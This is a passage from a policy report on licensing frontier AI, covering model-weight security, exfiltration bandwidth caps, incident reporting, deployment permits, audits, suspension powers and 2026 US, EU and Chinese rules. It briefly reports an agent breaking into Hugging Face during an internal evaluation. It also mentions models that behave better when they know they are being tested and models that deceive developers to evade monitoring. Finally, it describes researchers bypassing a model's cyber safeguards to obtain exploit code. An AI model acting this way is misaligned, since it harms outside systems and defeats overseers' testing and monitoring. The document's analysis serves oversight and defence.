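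Estimates of security across the industry are little more than informed guesswork. *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4, but added that no laboratory states its level publicly. If the estimate is right, most applicants would have to improve their security somewhat to get a permit that required SL3, and nearly all would at first be unable to get one that required SL4.

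### Turning a level into conditions

An agency could build permit conditions from RAND's lists of measures, because several SL3 measures set numerical requirements that an inspector can check. RAND warns, however, that the lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

The limits on access, for example, would let no one read the weights directly on an ordinary networked computer. Up to 100 people could run their own code on the weights through a channel that restricts what comes out. Up to 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 could make copies. Some of the specialists thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

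The holder would keep copies of the weights in a few central locations. Several people, including a senior executive, would have to approve each new full copy, and the holder would record it. A permit could also require the holder to report each one to the agency, so that officials always know how many copies exist and where.

The holder would hire an outside team of expert attackers to try to reach the weights, and would give them its designs, its code and an employee's login. This is a much better test than a review of documents. The holder would also screen everyone with access every six months and train staff to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a Defense Department finding that in almost 40 percent of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, someone had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

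The 2024 act's scoring fits badly with these measures because officials would weigh the factors against each other, so a well-secured data centre might make up for careless hiring. But a thief needs only one way in, and RAND stresses that extra spending against one kind of attack does not compensate for a gap elsewhere. The agency should set a minimum standard of defence against each kind of attack and refuse any applicant who falls short on even one.

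Minimum team sizes are hard on small firms. At SL3, the security team should have at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the staff, whichever is larger. A 60-person start-up that trained the $8 million example model would need 24 security staff, or 40 percent of its workforce. If each person cost $300,000, the team would cost $7.2 million a year, almost as much as the training run. The start-up could rent space from a host that already meets the standard, but it would still have to control its own employees' access.

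The permit should also expire. Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with fewer resources increasingly capable, so defences that stop a criminal gang this year may not stop it next year. Unlike a list of approved products, regular outside testing would show when a holder's defences have fallen behind.

### How a cap on outbound data buys time

Large model files take time to transfer, which helps defenders. Transferring one terabyte (8 × 10^12 bits) takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, or about 2.2 hours at one gigabit a second. A holder that limits the speed of outbound traffic therefore has longer to notice a theft and cut the connection.

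However, the thief may not need the full-size file. RAND advises defenders to assume that someone could steal a compressed four-bit version, which is a quarter the size of a 16-bit original and often still works well. The table also includes the example model from earlier sections and the much stricter cap of 400 kilobytes an hour that RAND suggests for researchers' access.

| What leaves | At 1 gigabit a second | At 100 megabits a second | At 400 kilobytes an hour |
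|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 22 hours | 285 years |
| The same model compressed, 250 gigabytes | 33 minutes | 5.6 hours | 71 years |
| Example model, 100 gigabytes | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours | 29 years |
| Example model compressed, 25 gigabytes | 3 minutes | 33 minutes | 7 years |

An agency could set the cap with a simple rule:

maximum outbound rate = smallest useful file ÷ time needed to detect and stop a theft

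Part of a model may be enough to be dangerous, so RAND recommends treating the useful size as at most a tenth of the full size. For the terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes. If the holder needs a week to detect a theft, the cap comes to about 1.3 megabits a second.

A popular service sends out too much data to run under a strict bandwidth cap. One that generates a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends out 32 megabits a second in answers alone. The holder therefore needs separate channels. Customers' answers can leave through a text-only channel, where monitoring software checks for output that no person could read. Everything else goes through a channel with the strict cap.

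The cap also has to apply to all accounts combined. RAND suggests that each approved researcher might get a quota of one gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. An attacker who controlled all 50 could take 600 gigabytes a year, or 60 percent of the terabyte model, although RAND also proposes keeping the total under 1 percent a year. The same attacker could take the compressed example model in about two weeks. RAND acknowledges that the method may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

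Some of the specialists thought such caps extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and disruptive. Based on the arithmetic, they seem worth requiring for very large models, but only if someone is monitoring the system. The contractors had access to Mythos Preview for weeks, far longer than the 22 hours of delay that a cap of 100 megabits a second would provide.

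### Security duties without a permit

Several laws and bills already deal with weight security, and nearly all let developers choose their own measures. California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they protect weights. In its comparison of these laws, CSIS is surprised that the framework Anthropic proposed to legislators includes no security measures, given how valuable the weights are to developers.

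The laws differ more over what happens after a theft. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the state laws treat an event as a reportable safety incident only if it causes actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. This is a serious gap because a competent thief would keep quiet, and any harm might come months later, when nobody could trace it to the stolen model. Officials need to hear about the theft while they can still warn the likely victims.

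Two federal proposals would close the gap by counting incidents that cause no harm. One is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in 2026. The other is the later House bill, under which unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights counts as an incident on its own.

| Rule | Must a developer report a theft that has caused no known harm? | Usual deadline |
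|---|---|---|
| California's S.B. 53 | No | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | 72 hours |
| Great American AI Act draft | Yes | 15 days |
| House bill | Yes | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Yes, if it is a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |

California's law and both federal texts shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Illinois has passed a similar bill, but CSIS gives the bill's usual deadline as 15 days and the Future of Privacy Forum gives 72 hours. Even 72 hours is a long time to wait for a report of stolen weights. Under the House bill, the period starts when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and by then the weights may have been gone for weeks. A permit could require a preliminary report within a day and the details later.

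The U.S. House bill would require a large developer's framework to cover cybersecurity for "nonpublic model weights", so the duty would not apply to weights that the developer has published. An independent auditor would check every year whether the developer had followed its framework. To prevent leaks, the developer could require this auditor to work on site and forbid copying or taking notes. The licensed bodies that assess the largest developers would have to report at least every six months.

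The draft Great American AI Act would also order studies of the security of weights and data centres, according to American Action Forum. Without those studies, any later permit agency would have to rely heavily on expert opinion from 2024.

A possession permit would add to these duties by requiring someone outside the company to approve its defences before it held the weights. It would also cover holders who are not developers, such as a cloud company or a bank with a copy of somebody else's model, which could fall outside S.B. 53, the RAISE Act and the House bill. Covering these holders is the stronger reason for the permit, because the additional copies are often the least well protected.

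### What guarding the file cannot prevent

A competitor can use distillation, which means training its own model on another model's answers, to obtain many of that model's abilities without obtaining its weights. This requires only a customer's access, which a possession permit would not cover. A cap on outbound data designed to protect the weights would hardly affect distillation, because a billion tokens of answers take up about four gigabytes, or 0.4 percent of the size of a one-terabyte model.

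RAND recommends limiting how fast each account can use the model. At 100 tokens a second, one account would need 116 days to collect a billion tokens, but 100 accounts could do it in 28 hours. RAND therefore also wants companies to look for unusual patterns across all accounts and to block queries that seem intended for distillation. These defences can fail because a business with many legitimate queries may look like someone copying the model. A distilled model learns only from the answers collected, so it may miss abilities that the queries didn't cover. Like identity checks, limits on customers' usage belong with the deployment permit.

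Insiders pose a different problem because they already have authorized access. Requiring two people to approve access stops one dishonest engineer, but not a chief executive who can order both to approve. An agency could require the holder to let its security chief refuse such an order and report it to officials. Neither measure keeps employees from taking their knowledge elsewhere. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal a valuable training method. Anyone who learned the method would still need the chips and data to use it, so such a leak would be most useful to well-funded rivals.

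An American permit would also not bind a foreign laboratory that publishes its own weights. If a thief posts an American model on a foreign website, its weights become public, and by RAND's rule, guarding a particular copy of them then achieves nothing.

### Fewer holders or richer targets

Supporters of possession permits can argue that fewer holders would mean fewer places from which weights could be stolen. Opponents can reply that permits would concentrate the most valuable models in a few firms and make those firms easier for spies to identify. Both effects are plausible, and their relative size depends on how much more effort attackers would put into targeting the remaining holders.

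At the 1 percent annual risk per holder assumed earlier for leaks, 20 holders of the same weights would have about an 18 percent chance of at least one theft in a year. If a permit requirement cuts the number of holders to five and nothing else changes, the chance falls to about 5 percent. Having fewer holders would increase the overall risk only if the annual chance of theft at each remaining holder rose to about 4 percent or more. That seems unlikely if the permit also improves their security, at least against criminals, who tend to choose the easiest target.

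The opponents' argument is stronger when the attacker is a state. RAND's security levels depend on both the attacker's skill and how much priority the attacker gives the target. A firm that holds one of ten good models may face a state's standard operations, most of which SL4 should stop. If permits left only two such firms, each might become a top priority, and nobody yet has a defence against a state's top-priority operations.

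A permit can improve security by limiting the number of copies of a model, because each extra copy gives a thief another chance to steal it. Limiting the number of firms that develop models helps much less, because the remaining firms' models become more valuable. Only a handful of firms build frontier models, and an agency should be careful not to drive out the smaller ones with requirements that their models don't justify.

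### Whether a delay is worth paying for

Strict security costs money and slows research. According to RAND, companies would have to give up much more productivity and convenience at SL4 than at lower levels. If another developer publishes equally capable weights a few months later, the security will have kept that capability from others for only those months.

Delaying attackers' access to a capable model by a few months helps against some dangers. According to CSIS, Mythos could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. If nobody steals the weights first, software companies can fix many such flaws before attackers have an equally capable model. A short delay helps less against biological weapons, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than patching a program.

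If security holds for each generation of models, defenders get a new head start every time, even though open models eventually catch up. They never get one if thieves can take every new model in its first week. The head start lasts until an open model catches up in the dangerous ability. General benchmarks may not show when that happens, since a model can match another on them and still be far worse at finding software flaws.

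These considerations favour ending security conditions when they stop being useful. Once comparable weights are public and tests confirm that they have the same dangerous abilities, the agency should let the holder drop the most expensive measures. The holder may keep some of them to protect its investment, but the government would no longer have a safety reason to require them.

A developer that plans to publish its weights would still need strong security until officials decided whether to permit release, even if it expected to publish only three months later. Until the tests are finished, nobody knows whether publication is safe, and a theft would take the decision away from both the developer and the officials. The developer could stop guarding the weights on the day it released them, but if permission were refused, it would have to pay for a level of security that it had never planned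 to maintain.

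## The permit to deploy a model

Both versions of the Center for AI Policy's model act would require a permit to deploy a frontier model. Most federal bills on frontier AI also focus on deployment, when officials have a finished model to examine. But a developer can use a model in several ways before the public sees it, so a law has to specify which of these uses count as deployment.

### What counts as deployment

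A new model usually reaches people in stages. The developer's own staff use it first. A few customers or outside testers then get a limited preview. After that, the developer may open a public service, publish the weights, or both.

A developer's internal use of a model can harm outsiders, but a law can easily omit it because no customer is involved. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models. The breach began during an internal evaluation and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A permit required only once a model has customers would not have covered the unreleased model.

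Requiring a permit for all internal use would be circular, though, because officials need test results to decide an application and the developer cannot test a model without running it. The law could exempt tests on isolated computers and require permission before staff give the model routine work or access to the company's systems. That rule would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test. The training permit should therefore require developers to keep tests isolated.

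The FRONTIER Act, the audit bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, defines deployment as making a frontier model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The definition excludes internal use and any access given to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Large developers would instead send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks of internal use, normally every three months. A company could finish a model and use it internally for weeks before the next summary was due.

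The 2024 model act handles previews by tying each permit to a specific set of users. Thezvi thinks this would make sense if a developer could choose between a fully broad permit and a narrow one, for research for example, with looser standards for the narrow one. Giving access to fifty identified security firms is less risky than giving it to the whole public, and officials could learn from what those firms find. But the act requires a new application for a "substantial" change in the user base, and a service that grows from one million anonymous users to ten million is much larger while offering almost the same kind of access. The permit should depend on whether access goes to identified users, anonymous users, or people who hold the weights.

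The U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), the bill that grew out of Senator Romney's framework, defines deployment as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a model "outside the custody of the developer", and it expressly includes open-source release. Because a hosted chatbot stays in the developer's custody, a company could argue that the definition covers published weights and copies sold to other hosts, but not a chatbot on its own website. The drafters are very unlikely to have intended this, and the House definition avoids the problem.

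Publishing a model's weights should need a separate decision, even if the public can already use the model through a hosted service. A developer that publishes the weights of a hosted model gives up the control that officials relied on when they approved the service. The House bill partly provides for this by listing the release of weights among the changes that can count as a substantial modification and so require a new report on the model's risks.

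### The seven factors in the 2024 act

Thezvi lists seven factors the agency would score in a deployment application. Five concern the developer's evidence and plans, and two concern what the model could do.

The developer would have to show that the model is "robustly aligned" under plausible conditions. Most of the evidence would come from tests, and the number of tests limits how low a failure rate they can establish. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, then with 95 percent confidence its true failure rate is below about 3/n. Ten thousand tests without a failure put the rate below 0.03 percent. For a service that answers 100 million requests a day, that could still mean up to 30,000 failures a day. Most would be trivial, but to show that dangerous failures happen less than once in 100 million requests, the developer would need about 300 million tests without one.

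The tests must also resemble real use. People who want to break a model's safeguards choose their questions deliberately, and a model that can tell when its developer is testing it may behave better in the test than afterwards. The House bill addresses a similar possibility by requiring developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. An agency should therefore give more weight to determined attacks by outside experts than to a long list of passed questions, and treat evidence of alignment as provisional until the model has been in use for some time.

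The plan for traceability could cover finding which account requested a piece of malicious code, or finding which model wrote it. Investigators can use account records to find the account. They can sometimes identify the model from watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in its output, though rewriting the text weakens them. Keeping good records also reduces privacy, because the developer has to store people's conversations. A permit could require long storage only for requests that the developer's software flags as dangerous.

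The oddest factor is a plan to prevent use, access and reverse engineering in places without adequate AI safety legislation. Thezvi objects that if the precautions are good enough, it should not matter where the users are. It is also unclear which officials would judge the laws of some 190 countries, and the United States itself has no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI. Preventing reverse engineering is easier to defend, since a foreign company that distils an American model can release the copy without its safeguards. But a developer would stop distillation by watching for suspicious patterns of use, wherever customers claim to be.

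The agency would also score the developer's plan for keeping later changes from making the system more dangerous. This puzzles thezvi, because fine-tuning should need a permit anyway. The factor still has some use because many developers train private variants on their own servers from examples that customers upload, and a customer could upload examples that weaken the model's refusals. The developer can screen the examples and retest the variant, whereas a permit requirement depends on the customer applying. The factor is also useful for plug-ins, since connecting a model to a company's payment system changes what it can damage without changing its weights.

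Another factor is the plan to monitor the system and shut it down if necessary. A company that hosts its own model can do this within minutes. If it has supplied the weights to three cloud companies, it needs contracts that require them to act just as fast. Shutting down a model can also do harm, for instance to a hospital that relies on it, so the plan should include an older model as a fallback. A company that publishes the weights can no longer meet most of these conditions.

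The two remaining factors officials would consider are whether the model could help with biological weapons, hacking and other direct means of causing catastrophe, and whether it could itself advance AI capabilities or survive, replicate and spread on its own. Thezvi is glad that the drafters listed shutdown and self-replication as well as the familiar weapons. The Romney bill, by contrast, would have forbidden its review office to require tests for anything but chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks.

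Adding up points has the same flaw here as it does for weight security, because excellent records and a good shutdown plan might offset a model's ability to guide an amateur through making a pathogen. A harmless model could also lose points for lacking plans it does not need. Officials should assess dangerous abilities first and use the result to decide how strong the other evidence must be.

### Audits instead of scoring

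The 2025 act moves most of this technical work to private auditors, whose reports the Frontier AI Administration would review. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy calls this "a second pair of eyes". The auditors would judge whether the safeguards against catastrophe are adequate, a single broad question in place of seven factors. Private firms can pay what the technical work costs, and the agency can stay small because it reviews audits rather than running every evaluation itself.

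The agency's review adds more if officials examine the model themselves than if they only read the auditor's report. Suppose auditors wrongly approve one dangerous model in five, and officials would independently make the same mistake equally often. Together they would let through one dangerous model in 25. Officials who only read the report will tend to miss whatever the auditor missed, so the rate could stay close to one in five. The agency therefore needs staff who can repeat at least some of the tests.

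Auditors also need oversight, and the FRONTIER Act has detailed rules for this, although its auditors could not stop a release. To get a licence to assess the largest developers, a body would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. It would send each report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer could not ask for it to be softened first. The body would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

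The bill is weaker on lawsuits, the other usual way to discipline assessors. The U.S. House of Representatives' text makes a licensed assessor immune from claims over a catastrophe, except for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct. Immunity may persuade firms to enter a business in which one mistake could bankrupt them. But it leaves loss of the licence as the main sanction, and officials will hesitate to revoke a licence if only two or three assessors can do the work. The drafters evidently expect a shortage, because the duty to hire an assessor begins only after the department has licensed one that can take more clients.

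A developer that can choose its auditor can choose a lenient one. For the separate yearly check on whether a large developer follows its own framework, the bill forbids financial ties between developer and auditor and any payment that depends on the result, but it doesn't stop the developer from switching auditors the next year. Under a permit law, the agency could assign auditors at random, as the 2024 act would do with its judges.

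The two texts also differ in what the auditor has to find. Under the House bill, safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits but has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. An auditor who instead had to find the safeguards against catastrophe adequate would have trouble approving a 1 percent chance of that disaster. The benefit test suits ordinary products better than products that could cause irreversible harm, especially if the developer supplies the estimate of the benefits.

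The House bill's assessors examine a company at least every six months, while a deployment permit depends on an audit of a particular system. A developer that releases a model every two months could release three between regular reports. The assessor would have to file an extra report within seven days of concluding that new capabilities had invalidated its last favourable finding, but by then the model may already be public.

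### Suspending a model after release

Any permit system needs a way to reverse an approval. The 2024 act would give the President emergency powers to suspend permits and seize weights. The 2025 version also has emergency procedures, and the Center for AI Policy says it would compensate innocent parties, who might include businesses that lose a service they depend on. Compensating them is fair and should also make officials less afraid to act on incomplete evidence.

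The FRONTIER Act contains the most carefully drafted suspension power, even though it doesn't require a permit. The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders covering development and internal use as well as deployment. An order could apply to particular users, purposes or channels of access, so the Secretary could forbid a developer to publish weights while allowing its hosted service to keep running. An order would take effect as soon as officials served it.

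A developer would have ten days to request a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. Together these could take 40 of the 45 days a provisional order can last, leaving five to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. In the meantime, courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A company that earns $1 billion a month from the model would lose about $1.5 billion in revenue if it went 45 days without it, so the Secretary would be under pressure to restrict as little as possible.

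The order would cover any version of the model made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging the weights, and any later model trained substantially on the original's outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who know of the order and act together with them. It would not bind a university that downloaded the weights a month earlier and is acting on its own. The Secretary might be able to issue a separate order to someone who fine-tuned the model, because the way the bill counts compute may make that person a frontier developer too. That power would not extend to someone who only runs an unaltered copy, because they have trained nothing.

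The section would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Congress would thus limit the improvised use of other laws, such as the export controls of 2026. But an agency could avoid this limit by giving foreign policy or a less immediate danger as its reason.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. Their AI Kill Switch Act would require covered companies to keep the ability to stop their systems, and the department could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, as Broadband Breakfast reports. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. The bill covers only systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and that earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A new model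 has no earnings from the previous year, and a developer that gives its weights away may never earn that much from them, so the bill would apply mostly to successful services that are already easy to switch off.

### Four attempts in Congress

None of the four main federal proposals would require the explicit approval that the model acts require. The federal proposals range from requiring a review with a possible veto to requiring a published report.

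| Proposal | Before release | Who decides | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024 | Developer tests the model and notifies officials, who may review and prohibit it | An under secretary of commerce | Count as deployment |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Developer must take part in government testing | Department of Energy runs the tests | Count as deployment |
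| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developer publishes a risk report, at the latest on the day of release | Developer, unless the Secretary of Commerce issues an emergency order | Can require a new risk report |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Government could block certain models | Unsettled | No reported provision |

The Romney bill comes closest to a permit. After a developer gave notice, the under secretary could begin a review, would have 90 days to finish it, and could prohibit deployment if the model's risks were not sufficiently mitigated. The developer could ask for a second 90-day review and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have another 90 days to decide. Including five days to announce the result of each review, the process could take 280 days. Knowingly deploying a prohibited model would be punishable by up to ten years in prison.

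The U.S. Congress' bill does not explicitly require the developer to wait for the review to end. It bans deploying only models that officials have already prohibited, so a company could give notice on Monday and publish the weights on Tuesday. Officials would then be reviewing a model that thousands of people already had. The bill let the Secretary set timelines by regulation, which could probably have closed this gap, but a rule this important belongs in the statute. The bill also covers only models that are "accessible to users in the United States", which is an awkward condition because the review is supposed to happen before anyone has access.

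Its measure of danger disadvantages later open releases. Officials would compare a model with what a person could do without any covered frontier model. If one such model's weights were already public, a second model with the same abilities would add little danger, but officials would still rate it as dangerous as the first. The FRONTIER Act similarly disregards information that is publicly accessible elsewhere only if the source is not a foundation model. Both rules stop developers from justifying each release by pointing to the last one, but they also block some releases that change almost nothing.

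Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data or weights on request. Anyone who deployed such a system without complying would owe at least $1 million a day. Developers would not have to pass the tests, but officials could still slow a release by asking for more material. The department would need to protect any weights it collected as securely as the developers do. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and in the programme's first year the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight.

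Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would have to file a statement and pay a fee before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model. This is weaker than a permit because the statement lists only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no power to reject it on the grounds that a model is dangerous. The developer can publish its report on the model at the same time as the model, so the emergency power is nearly useless for open weights unless the developer announces its plans early. Requiring 30 days' notice before publishing weights would fix this without creating a permit.

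As introduced, the bill might also prevent states from creating deployment permits. It would bar new state obligations on developers in several areas, and it describes outside auditing and verification as including requirements to obtain "approval" as a condition of releasing a model. Rep. Trahan's office says the targets are the California, New York and Illinois frontier safety laws. On November 19, 2026, Trahan released a revised outline that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A state permit would have a much better chance of surviving under that version, though the sponsors have not published the full text.

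The Senate draft might restore a federal veto. According to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), the draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block the release of certain models it considers unsafe. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were still negotiating how much power the government would have and who would run the tests, and they had not published any text. The result would resemble the House bill's emergency orders if the government had to prove its case before blocking a model, but it would effectively be a permit requirement if developers could not release a model until officials had finished testing it.

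The Romney bill expired with the last Congress, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill has not become law. The U.S. House of Representatives sent the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23, 2026, and the bill was still pending there in September. Any bill that has not passed by early January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so Thune will lose control of the Senate floor and Cruz will lose control of the Commerce Committee. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain because the White House remains Republican (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

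### The rules in Europe and China

Neither the European Union nor China generally requires a developer to get official approval before publishing weights. The EU's rules cover publication but impose duties instead. China has something close to a permit, but it applies to public services.

The EU's AI Act applies when a developer places a general-purpose model on the European market, whether through a programming interface or as a download. It mostly exempts purely internal use that is not essential to a product for others and does not affect people's rights. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk from that level, so the developer must evaluate it, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The developer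 can release the model without waiting for a decision.

Once a model is on the market, the Commission can evaluate it, demand safeguards, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties began to apply to new models in August 2025, and the power to fine developers followed a year later. A recall of a model whose weights have been published could do little more than close the developer's download page.

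Open-source developers are exempt from preparing the technical documentation that other developers must give to regulators and to companies building on their models, if they publish the weights and information about the model's design and use under a free and open licence. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, it also doesn't apply to models whose licences bar commercial use or restrict companies above a certain number of users, so some models that people call open do not qualify.

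The 6 × 10^24 FLOP example model would qualify if its developer chose a suitable licence and the Commission did not designate it as a systemic risk. Someone who fine-tuned it would normally take on a developer's duties only after using more than a third of the original computation, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP. At the prices assumed earlier, that would cost about $2.8 million, far more than removing a model's refusals. The EU therefore does not impose these duties on most people who make small modifications, even dangerous ones, and relies on the original developer to anticipate such changes.

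China's main rules are the interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They do not cover organisations that develop or use the technology without offering such a service to that public. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. The filing is not officially a licence, but regulators test the service and can refuse to accept the filing, so in practice the provider needs their agreement before launching it. The Cyberspace Administration of China had recorded 302 such services by the end of 2024.

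The tests deal mainly with what the service will say. A 2024 technical document called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and required at least 90 percent of the sampled answers to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. Political content is prominent among the listed risks. A model could pass these tests and still be able to help with a sophisticated cyberattack.

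The measures mention programming interfaces as a way of providing a service, but not the publication of weights. They therefore cover DeepSeek's public chatbot in China, but on their wording, posting the weights of R1 did not by itself require a filing. The same goes for Alibaba's Qwen models. Running the weights at home in the United States also requires no Chinese permission. A Chinese company that builds a public chatbot on downloaded weights must deal with the authorities itself, and the 2024 document required it to use a base model that had already gone through the filing. A laboratory that wants Chinese businesses to adopt its open model thus has a commercial reason to file.

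## How the United States used export licences and release approvals in 2026

No US statute requires a permit to deploy a frontier model, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed a very similar requirement on two of Anthropic's models. It used export law, which Congress wrote mainly for goods, software and technical knowledge that leave the country. How well that law fits AI depends on whether the developer provides a private copy of the weights, answers from a hosted model, or a file that anyone can download.

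### What counts as exporting a model

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the main export rules for civilian technology with military uses, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Whether a company needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, who will receive it and how they will use it. Revealing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export, called a "deemed export", to that person's home country. Foreign persons include nearly everyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so a developer can make a deemed export by sharing controlled source code with a colleague in the same office.

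Giving someone a private copy of the weights fits these definitions fairly well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says access to the weights is probably a release of technology, because the weights and architecture together make up the whole working model.

Export rules fit access to a hosted model much less well. The customer sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the weights or the code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because it reveals nothing. BIS had also issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026, the House passed a bill to let BIS control remote access, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access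 Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, which suggests that the House thought BIS did not already have that power.

Commerce's best reply is that a foreign laboratory can distil a hosted model, so access eventually gives away the technology. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. An engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from object code, the version a computer runs, yet the rules exclude object code from deemed exports. If anything, the case for excluding access to a hosted model is stronger, because distillation does not recover the original weights.

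The export rules do not apply to technology or software that its owner has made available to the public without restricting further distribution. Posting a file on an open website counts, so people abroad can download weights published this way without anyone needing a licence. According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic might have invoked this exclusion for its own models because so many people used them. That argument seems weak, since Anthropic had made its models' answers widely available but kept the weights private.

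### The rule for closed weights that Commerce dropped

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published a rule that made model weights a controlled item for the first time. The rule required a licence to export to any country the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but exempted open-weight models, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains.

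The rule also covered some closed models built on open ones. A company that downloaded open weights, trained them further and kept the result private would need an export licence only if its own training exceeded both 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP and 25 percent of the model's total training computation. Ordinary fine-tuning would not be covered. For the 6 × 10^24 FLOP example model, the company would need a licence only if it added more than four times the original computation, which would cost about $35 million at the prices assumed earlier.

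Another provision would have relaxed the control as open models improved. A closed model would have needed no licence if training it took less computation than matching the best open-weight model. If matching that model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have been exempt. The same reasoning supports ending costly security conditions once comparable weights are public. But officials would have had to estimate how much computation it takes to match a model, and overall performance is a poor guide to dangerous abilities.

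In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. Harvard Law Review treats it as rescinded, while Mayer Brown describes a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, Commerce entered 2026 with no active rule for model weights or for access to hosted models.

### From the June order to the worldwide shutdown

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding software vulnerabilities, and it limited access to selected partners. The administration began work on an executive order. President Trump called off a first signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. He signed a version on June 2.

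The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directed agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Agencies would also design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose trusted partners who would get it early. The 30 days would come before the release to those partners, so the public might wait considerably longer.

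Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This disclaimer limits only the powers that the section itself might seem to create. Section 5 leaves every department's existing legal authority intact, including Commerce's authority over exports.

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers that block many cybersecurity requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive work.

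Amazon researchers then bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that officials had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own systems, possibly within weeks. The need to harden government systems is a reason to delay any model with such abilities, even if no one has bypassed its safeguards. A developer could resolve a complaint about one bypass by fixing it, but could not speed up the government's work on its own systems.

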